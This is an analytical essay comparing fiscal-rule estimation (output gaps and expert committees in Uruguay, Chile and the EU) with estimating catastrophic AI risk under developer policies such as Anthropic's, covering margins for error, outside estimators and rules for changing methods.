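Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

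Suppose the combined gain in one year is 30-fold. If the normal rate is ninefold a year, progress is about 1.5 times as fast as normal (log 30 ÷ log 9), which is short of the doubling that marks the threshold. If the normal rate is fivefold a year, a doubling requires only a 25-fold gain, and the company has crossed the threshold. Overestimating the normal rate would therefore delay the safeguards, just as overestimating potential output lets a government overspend.

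Comparing progress with past rates makes the test less dependent on a guess, but somebody must still decide when AI contributions became significant. The wording has also changed since February 2026, when the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not in researchers' productivity, and said that the change did not significantly alter the policy. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that progress in capabilities was accelerating but had not doubled.

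Anthropic had already acknowledged the difficulty with an earlier version of the threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. When it ruled this out for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it said that doing so with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its risk report that month rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support the rating, partly because of weaknesses in the overall argument and in how Anthropic had interpreted its evidence on the use of its models.

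### Why no later figure settles the question

Later data usually narrow disputes about a past output gap. Economists may still disagree about its exact size, but they can compare early and later estimates to measure how far off the first ones were, as they did for Spain's 2007 gap.

No equivalent test exists for a small probability of catastrophe. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly probability at 0.1% and another at 1%, and an observer initially considers the two estimates equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the observer should give the lower estimate a probability of about 52%. Reaching 90% would take roughly 240 years without a catastrophe. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although a new model could change it within months. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability of the higher estimate to about 91%,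 but the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years gives only an upper bound on the risk. That absence is consistent with a wide range of estimates, including some far above any limit a regulator might choose. It also cannot show whether developers' ratings have been too optimistic on average.

Developers can still correct a past rating when they learn something new about their own systems. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its misuse filters had contained a gap for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The correction concerned the state of a safeguard and did not establish how likely a catastrophe had been during those months.

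### Near misses and tests of single steps

Supporters of risk estimates reply that the parts of an estimate can be tested even if the total cannot. Koessler and colleagues suggest using data on near misses and small-scale harm to find out which capabilities would make the risk unacceptable. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and incident reports show two of them failing together four times a year. If tests show that the third fails once in 100 attempts, the estimated frequency is 0.04 a year, or one catastrophe every 25 years. A regulator can check both inputs before any catastrophe occurs. But the estimate assumes that the third safeguard fails no more often when the other two have failed, and a single cause, such as a stolen password, could defeat all three.

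*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to use Bayesian statistics to update an expert's probability estimate with test results. Suppose an expert gives one step a 50% chance of success and is as confident as if they had seen two successes in four attempts. If a test then produces three successes in 20 attempts, the combined record is five in 24, and the estimate falls to 21%. In the five-step attack above, this change alone lowers the probability of overall success from 3.1% to 1.3%.

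Numerical predictions of frequent harms can also be checked. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out, if a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and yearly losses barely change, analysts know that something in the model is wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The numerical check is still imperfect, because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks.

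Anthropic cited actual incidents when it changed its misalignment rating in August, which shows that near misses can affect an official estimate. It is difficult to judge whether the change was too large or too small, because experts tend to give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure and a rating in words does not show how much weight the incidents received.

A laboratory trial can measure whether a novice completes a step, but not how many people would attempt an attack or whether analysts have left out the most important scenario. Those parts of the estimate still depend on judgement, and a long period without a catastrophe does little to correct errors in that judgement.

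## Which designs protect a limit from errors in the estimate behind it?

An estimate can mislead through noise, bias or manipulation. Noise is error that is as likely to make a budget look too good as too bad. Bias is error in one direction, like the optimism in the EU's estimates before 2008. Manipulation is choosing a number, method or definition because of the result it gives. A design that removes one of these can leave the others.

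### An observable limit, with the estimate used only to set it

Officials can use an estimate once, to set a limit, and then check compliance against something they can count. The EU's net expenditure paths have worked this way since 2024. This removes most of the noise from enforcement, but any bias in the estimate stays in the path until the next negotiation.

The idea had wide support before the EU adopted it. In 2019, Zsolt Darvas of Bruegel noted that reform proposals from experts at the Commission, the IMF, the OECD, the French and German economic councils and the European Fiscal Board had much in common. They recommended one target, for public debt, and one operating rule, for the growth of net spending.

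Uruguay's 2020 fiscal rule, by contrast, included a spending cap whose level depended entirely on an estimate. Spending is easy to count, but it could grow in real terms no faster than estimated potential output. The rule also had a structural balance target and a cap on yearly net borrowing. In early 2022, the same set of expert forecasts gave potential growth of 2.1% or 2.3% a year, depending on how officials combined them. With spending before interest at about 28% of GDP, that difference changes permitted spending by about 0.3% of GDP after five years.

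Uruguay's government dropped the spending cap from January 2026. In *Estrategia Fiscal de Uruguay 2025-2029*, an economy ministry presentation, Benítez (2026) explained that the cap had relied on "uncertain and biased" estimates of potential growth and that three simultaneous targets could contradict one another. But the ministry kept the structural balance target, which also depends on an estimate of potential output, so poor estimates cannot be the only reason for dropping the cap.

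The timing suggests another reason for abolishing the cap. Uruguay's fiscal council, which checks the ministry's calculations, found that the government had missed the spending cap in 2025 while meeting its structural and borrowing targets. Rodríguez Collazo (2026), in *El panorama fiscal de 2025, desafíos en la evaluación y perspectivas*, points out that the year's spending included bills that the previous government had postponed, but the breach was still obvious. An economist interviewed in Búsqueda's *En 2027 habrá “mayor atención” sobre el plan fiscal* said that the old cap was easy to communicate and had helped restrain the budget. A limit that anyone can check is harder to evade unnoticed, which also gives a government a reason to abolish it.

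An observable limit can also stop tracking the quantity it should control. A government that keeps to its spending path will still run a large deficit if a property boom ends and tax revenue collapses.

Koessler and colleagues proposed this design for AI in 2024, deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. Drift is a larger danger for AI than for fiscal rules. Suppose analysts set the threshold at the capability with which 1,000 attackers would cause the maximum acceptable damage in a year. If the number of attackers doubles, expected damage doubles too, even though the model's test results stay the same. EU governments renegotiate their spending paths every four to seven years. An AI threshold would need much more frequent review, preferably on dates set in advance, so that developers do not reopen it only when it becomes inconvenient. The fixed dates are an inference from the fiscal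 record and are not part of the 2024 proposal.

### Outside estimators

Moving the estimate out of the finance ministry mainly guards against manipulation. Chile's expert panels are the best-known example, and Uruguay has used a similar committee since 2021.

The committee has seven to 15 members, most of them institutions such as consultancies, universities and research centres. The government appoints the members, who are unpaid, according to González and Rodríguez (2025) in *Propuestas para continuar fortaleciendo el marco fiscal en Uruguay*. The fiscal council suggests two candidates for each vacant seat. The president has since ratified the current membership with the council's support, according to a Presidencia de la República resolution.

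In October 2021, the ministry asked the 11 members at the time to forecast investment, the labour force and productivity for each year to 2030. Nine replied. Officials took the median forecast for each variable and year and put the medians into a production function, which gave average potential growth of 2.1% a year (Consejo Fiscal Asesor, *Informe sobre el cálculo del Resultado Fiscal Estructural al cierre de 2021*, 2022). The ministry had earlier estimated 2.3%. The outside forecasts lowered the estimate, as one would expect if the ministry had been optimistic, but a gap of 0.2 points in one round is weak evidence of that.

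The committee also influenced only a small part of the structural balance. The government's 2021 deficit was 3.8% of GDP. Removing one-off items, which the ministry identified, lowered it to 3.0%. Adjusting for the business cycle with the committee's estimates lowered it half as much, to 2.6%. The estimated output gap was −4.3%, so each point of the gap changed the balance by about 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 in the average EU country.

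Later rounds show how much outside forecasts can differ from official ones. The table gives forecasts of Uruguay's actual GDP growth, in percent, from El Observador's *La economía de 2026 pisa el freno* (2026), Rodríguez Collazo and El Cronista.

| Year | Experts, mid-2025 | Experts, February 2026 | Experts, May 2026 | Ministry, 2025 budget | Ministry, mid-2026 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
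| 2025 | 2.5 | 2.0 | – | 2.6 | – | 1.8 |
| 2026 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 2027 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | – |

In mid-2025 the experts and the ministry made nearly the same mistake about the current year. Independence did not make the experts more accurate at that point, but it let them correct their forecasts sooner. By February 2026 the experts had cut their forecasts for all three years, while the ministry waited for the national accounts. A member of the fiscal council said in Búsqueda's *Regla fiscal* (2026) that the delay had somewhat surprised the council.

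The committee's estimate of potential growth for 2026–2029 also fell, from 2.25% in July 2025 to 2.1% in February and 1.9% in May. It may still be too high. Rodriguez (2025) noted in *El escenario de crecimiento economico y la institucionalidad fiscal* that the experts' figure of about 2.3% was clearly above average growth over the previous five years, though those years included the pandemic. Aldo Lema, a former council member who now sits on the committee in a personal capacity, called even 2.1% optimistic in El Observador's *Menor crecimiento* (2026) and put potential growth nearer 1.5%. Because the committee's estimate is a median, a view as low as his barely affects it.

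González and Rodríguez recommend replacing institutional members with individual experts, partly because an institution tends to submit its internal consensus. They also recommend requiring members to justify their forecasts, which they report made Chile's estimates more accurate. Colombia instead moved the committee's work to its fiscal council and replaced the oil price forecast with a historical average, which nobody can influence but which adjusts slowly to a lasting change in the market.

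Outside estimation takes money as well as council members' time. Uruguay's council has three unpaid members and a part-time secretary paid by the Inter-American Development Bank. The rules require the council to meet twice a year, but it met 38 times in 2023.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and SaferAI's expert estimates for ransomware are early steps toward outside estimation in AI. Neither works like Chile's arrangement, because Anthropic still sets its own ratings and no limit depends on SaferAI's numbers. Recruiting experts could also be difficult, since only nine of the 43 SaferAI approached took part.

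The fiscal record suggests some design features for an AI panel, though these are inferences, not existing proposals. Members could estimate the inputs to a risk model, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a novice completes one step, and a published formula could combine them. This would give a member who wants a particular final answer less control over it. Members should also start from the same data. Uruguay's council suspected that its members disagreed in the first round partly because no public series existed for the variables, so they may have defined them differently. AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence, including test results and records of misuse, so a panel without access to it would be independent but poorly informed.

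### Fixing the estimate when the decision is made

A government can be judged on the figures it had when it drew up its budget. Later revisions then do not change the verdict, and officials cannot improve a past result by re-estimating the trend. Chile largely follows this practice.

Freezing an estimate does not make it more accurate. Freezing the 2007 estimate would have protected Spain from a retrospective reprimand, but Spain would have been just as unprepared for the crisis.

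Keeping every vintage addresses that weakness, because comparing estimates reveals bias that no single estimate can show. Burriel and colleagues could measure the EU's optimism only because the Commission's old forecasts had survived. Uruguay's ministry publishes each expert's answers without names, so anyone can trace how the forecasts for 2026 fell from one round to the next.

A government can also leave its judgment of a past budget unchanged and correct for the estimate's error in later budgets. Germany does something similar with borrowing. Its constitution requires officials to record departures from the limit in a control account, and the government must reduce a debit above 1.5% of GDP as the economy allows. A second account could record errors in the estimates. With the EU's average errors for 2003–2007, it would have reached about 6.5% of GDP, and working that off over ten years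 would have taken about two-thirds of a percent of GDP a year. The drawbacks are that later governments have to correct for mistakes they did not make, and that the final revisions may also be wrong.

For AI, a dated record of each estimate would be easy to keep, and Anthropic's versioned policies and periodic risk reports already provide part of one. Fixing the verdict on compliance is more complicated, because a budget year ends but a released model can go on causing harm. An estimate fixed at release could reasonably determine whether the developer followed the rules, but it should not determine whether the model stays available after new evidence has raised the estimated risk. Anthropic treated these questions separately in August 2026, when it revised an old rating for the worse after finding a gap in its misuse filters.

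Past estimates of AI risk will be less informative than past budget estimates, because no later figure reveals the true probability of a catastrophe. They can still help researchers check whether experts tend to misjudge the parts that people can test, such as how well novices do in a laboratory.

### Combining several methods or institutions

Averaging estimates reduces noise when the errors are independent. It also makes it harder to pick the single method that gives the most convenient answer. If n estimates each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

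s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose four institutions each have a typical output gap error of 1.5 points. If their errors are independent, averaging the four estimates reduces the typical error to 0.75 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it only to about 1.3 points. In practice, the correlations are probably high. All eight methods that Orphanides and van Norden tested underestimated the American output gap at business cycle peaks, so their average would have been too low.

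The way a rule combines several estimates can decide whether a country complies. Darvas compared four estimates of Italy's 2018 structural deficit (2.2%, 1.7%, 1.4% and 1.4% of GDP), which have a median of 1.55% and a mean of about 1.7%. Under a hypothetical limit of 1.6%, Italy would comply on the median but fail on the mean. It would also fail if one estimate above the limit were enough for a breach, but comply if all four had to be above it.

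In Uruguay's first expert round, one anonymous member forecast productivity growth of 32.5% for 2026, followed by a fall of 10% in 2027, probably because they misunderstood the question. The other eight forecasts for 2026 lay between 0.4% and 2.6%. The ministry's use of medians protected the result from this member's numbers. The median of all nine forecasts for 2026 was 1.4%, but the mean would have been 4.7%.

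Using medians did not solve every problem. When the council calculated potential growth separately for each expert, the results for 2021–2030 ranged from 1.3% to 5.6% a year. The highest estimate would make the economy about 50% larger in 2030 than the lowest. Dropping the two extremes and averaging the rest gave 2.3%, compared with the official 2.1%, and the council suggested that the ministry consider this procedure. The ministry replied in a working paper, *Tratamiento de Datos del Comité de Expertos* (2022), that 2.3% confirmed its own calculation and that it would not change the method for the time being. That reasoning is odd, because the method it was defending had given 2.1%. The 2.3% figure matched the estimate the ministry had made before consulting the experts.

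Combining methods has another drawback when each one has legal force, because officials have to choose between them when their results conflict, as they did under the EU's old rules. A formula written in advance avoids that choice, but whoever writes it has to decide how to treat outliers and conflicting results.

The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean matters much more for small probabilities. Suppose one group puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the developer is about five times over it by the ordinary average and exactly at it by the geometric mean. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the probability of a catastrophe,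 so it suits a limit on that probability better.

SaferAI's comparison of human experts with a language model found that the estimate depends heavily on who makes it. Averaging would also hide this, the comparison's most useful finding, so an AI limit would need both the combined figure and the individual estimates.

### A margin for error

An estimation margin is the distance between the limit and the value a government or company aims for. It protects against noise of a known size. For a fiscal limit, if errors follow a normal distribution and are zero on average, the formula is:

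balance to aim for = limit + z × semi-elasticity × typical gap error

The number z depends on what chance of exceeding the limit the government will accept, and it is about 1.645 for a 5% chance. The Fiscal Compact limits the structural deficit to 0.5% of GDP. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5 and a typical gap error (one standard deviation) of 1.5 points, the government must aim for an estimated structural surplus of about 0.7% of GDP (−0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5 × 1.5) to hold the chance of a breach to 5%. If it aims exactly at the limit, the chance is 50%. These figures are illustrative and leave out errors in the budget data and the semi-elasticity.

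The same reasoning applies to a risk threshold, except that errors in small probabilities are better described as factors than as points. Suppose the limit on the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year and the median estimate is 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that the error is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Although the median is half the limit, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is about 38%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a median of about 1 in 440,000, which is the limit divided by 10 to the power of 1.645, or about 44.

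| Accepted chance of exceeding the limit | Structural balance to aim for, with a deficit limit of 0.5% of GDP | Median risk to aim for, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 25% | 0.0% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 10% | +0.5% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 5% | +0.7% | 1 in 440,000 |
| 1% | +1.2% | 1 in 2.1 million |

All numbers in the table are illustrative, and applying the fiscal method to AI risk is an inference. The factor of ten is an assumption, though SaferAI's human and language-model estimates sometimes differed by at least that much.

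In the lognormal example, high values also raise the average far above the median. With a median of 1 in 20,000, the average is about 1 in 1,400, seven times the limit. A regulator who limits the average probability would therefore reject a system that a regulator who limits the median would accept. A law that sets a risk threshold has to specify whether the threshold applies to the average or the median.

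*Fiscal policy and the assessment of output gaps in real time*, a 2019 discussion paper, treats the output gap as a risk to manage rather than a fact. As an illustration, suppose the typical error is 1.5 points. An estimated gap of −1% then gives about a 75% chance that output really is below potential, so a government that stimulates the economy on that evidence has about a one in four chance of making a boom worse. At an estimated gap of −2.5%, that chance falls to about 5%. A government could therefore let the automatic stabilisers work in mild slumps and reserve extra spending for deep ones.

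The practical evidence on margins is mostly indirect. An overestimate of Chile's trend GDP allowed extra spending of roughly 0.7% of GDP a year. The country's original target, a structural surplus of 1% of GDP, would have been large enough to absorb this error, but by then the government was aiming for a deficit, so the error added to its debt.

Uruguay's new rule includes a ceiling on net debt of 65% of GDP. In July 2026, El País (2026) reported the fiscal council's warning that the official plan assumed a more favourable economic scenario than the experts did. The ministry projected net debt of 62.7% of GDP in 2029, and the council calculated 63.5% using the experts' growth forecasts. The difference was about a third of the margin between the ministry's projection and the ceiling. In its reply, the Ministerio de Economía y Finanzas (2026) emphasised that the higher figure was still below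 the ceiling. Because of the margin, compliance did not depend on whose forecast was right, but the ministry was also under less pressure to correct its own.

A margin designed for random error can be too small if the estimates are also biased. The EU's first estimates for the boom years were 1.29 points too favourable on average. A government that aimed for a surplus of 0.7% would therefore have had an average true balance of about −0.6%, and would have exceeded the limit slightly more than half the time. Covering the bias too would have required an estimated surplus of about 2%. In the AI example, if every estimate is ten times too low, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit rises from 5% to about 26%, even at a median of 1 in 440,000.

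A margin that moves a government from a structural deficit of 0.5% of GDP to a surplus of 0.7% means borrowing about 1.2% of GDP less every year. In Germany that is more than €50 billion, over three times the federal borrowing limit. Better estimates reduce this cost only slowly. If averaging four correlated estimates lowers the gap error from 1.5 to 1.3 points, the required surplus falls by less than 0.2% of GDP.

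A lower required median could force an AI company to delay a release or add expensive safeguards, which gives it a reason to understate its uncertainty. Using an error factor of three instead of ten raises the required median about sevenfold, from 1 in 440,000 to 1 in 61,000. A company could therefore pass by narrowing its stated range without lowering its estimate of the risk. In fiscal policy, the size of the error can be checked against old vintages of the estimates. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risk, so someone other than the developer would have to set the error factor.

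### Rules for changing the method

Some changes of method correct faults, so a rule that forbids all changes would lock in bad estimates. But a government that chooses when to change the method, and in which direction, can manipulate the estimate. Rules set in advance address this by fixing who must review a change, when it takes effect, and how officials report its consequences.

The most useful requirement is to calculate past results under both the old and new methods. Without the old figure, the fall in Chile's 2025 structural deficit from 3.7% to 3.1% of GDP would look like an improvement in its finances. With both figures, a legislature can also consider whether to change the limit. The methods differed by 0.9 points for Chile's 2026 projection, so a target deficit of 2.6% under the new method is equivalent to about 3.5% under the old one. A government that wants to correct the estimate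 without loosening the limit can lower the target deficit by 0.9 points. If it prefers more room to spend, it can propose that openly.

Uruguay has part of such a system. In an August 2025 decree, the Ministerio de Economía y Finanzas (2025) replaced the production function, citing its volatility, sensitivity to revisions and tendency to systematic errors in real time. Officials now estimate the gap over a two-year horizon with a model that draws on several economic series, and over three to five years with a model that uses only GDP, with data since 1955. The decree also requires the ministry to submit future changes of method to the fiscal council for evaluation.

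The council's opinion does not bind the ministry, as became clear in 2022 with its suggestion about combining the experts' answers. González and Rodríguez recommend a "comply or explain" duty, which would require the ministry to adopt the council's advice or publicly justify not doing so. They also describe how the ministry moved the limit directly, by raising its structural deficit target for 2024 from 2.6% to 2.9% of GDP, arguing that lower inflation would reduce tax revenue. The council accepted that the argument might be sound but judged that changing a target can damage credibility more than an occasional, well-explained miss.

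After Uruguay's spending cap ended, the government's compliance in 2025 was in effect calculated twice, under the old rules and the new ones. The council applied the rules in force that year and found that the government had missed one of three limits. The ministry applied the framework that replaced them and reported full compliance. Both assessments are public, so readers can see that they differ because of the rules, not the accounts. According to Rodríguez Collazo, the council will keep monitoring spending growth although it is no longer a target.

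The new framework is less exact about what follows a breach. A June 2026 decree, published as IMPO's *Reglamentacion de disposiciones de las leyes Nros. 19.889, 19.924 y 20.446* (2026), repealed the 2021 decree that first set out the method. According to El País, the council objected that the new decree was not precise enough about how large a correction must be or how quickly the government must make it. Setting the method in advance is less useful if the government can still decide the consequences after a breach.

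The main drawback of such rules is delay. Chile's copper formula had a real fault, and a waiting period would have prolonged it. An exception for plain errors would help, as long as an outside body decides what counts as one.

METR's correction of its time horizon software in March 2026 is the closest AI example, because the analysts recalculated the results and reported how much they had changed. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in 2026 and said the change did not significantly alter the policy. A calculation under both wordings, for the same models and period, would let outsiders check that claim.

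A rule requiring such calculations is an inference from the fiscal cases. Developers would have to keep older models and test tasks available so that they could recalculate results. The rule would also need a default for when a model passes under one method and fails under the other. The cautious choice is to apply the stricter result until an independent reviewer has examined the change. This would cause some delay for developers with sound corrections, but it would prevent developers from benefiting by adopting a convenient correction just before a release.
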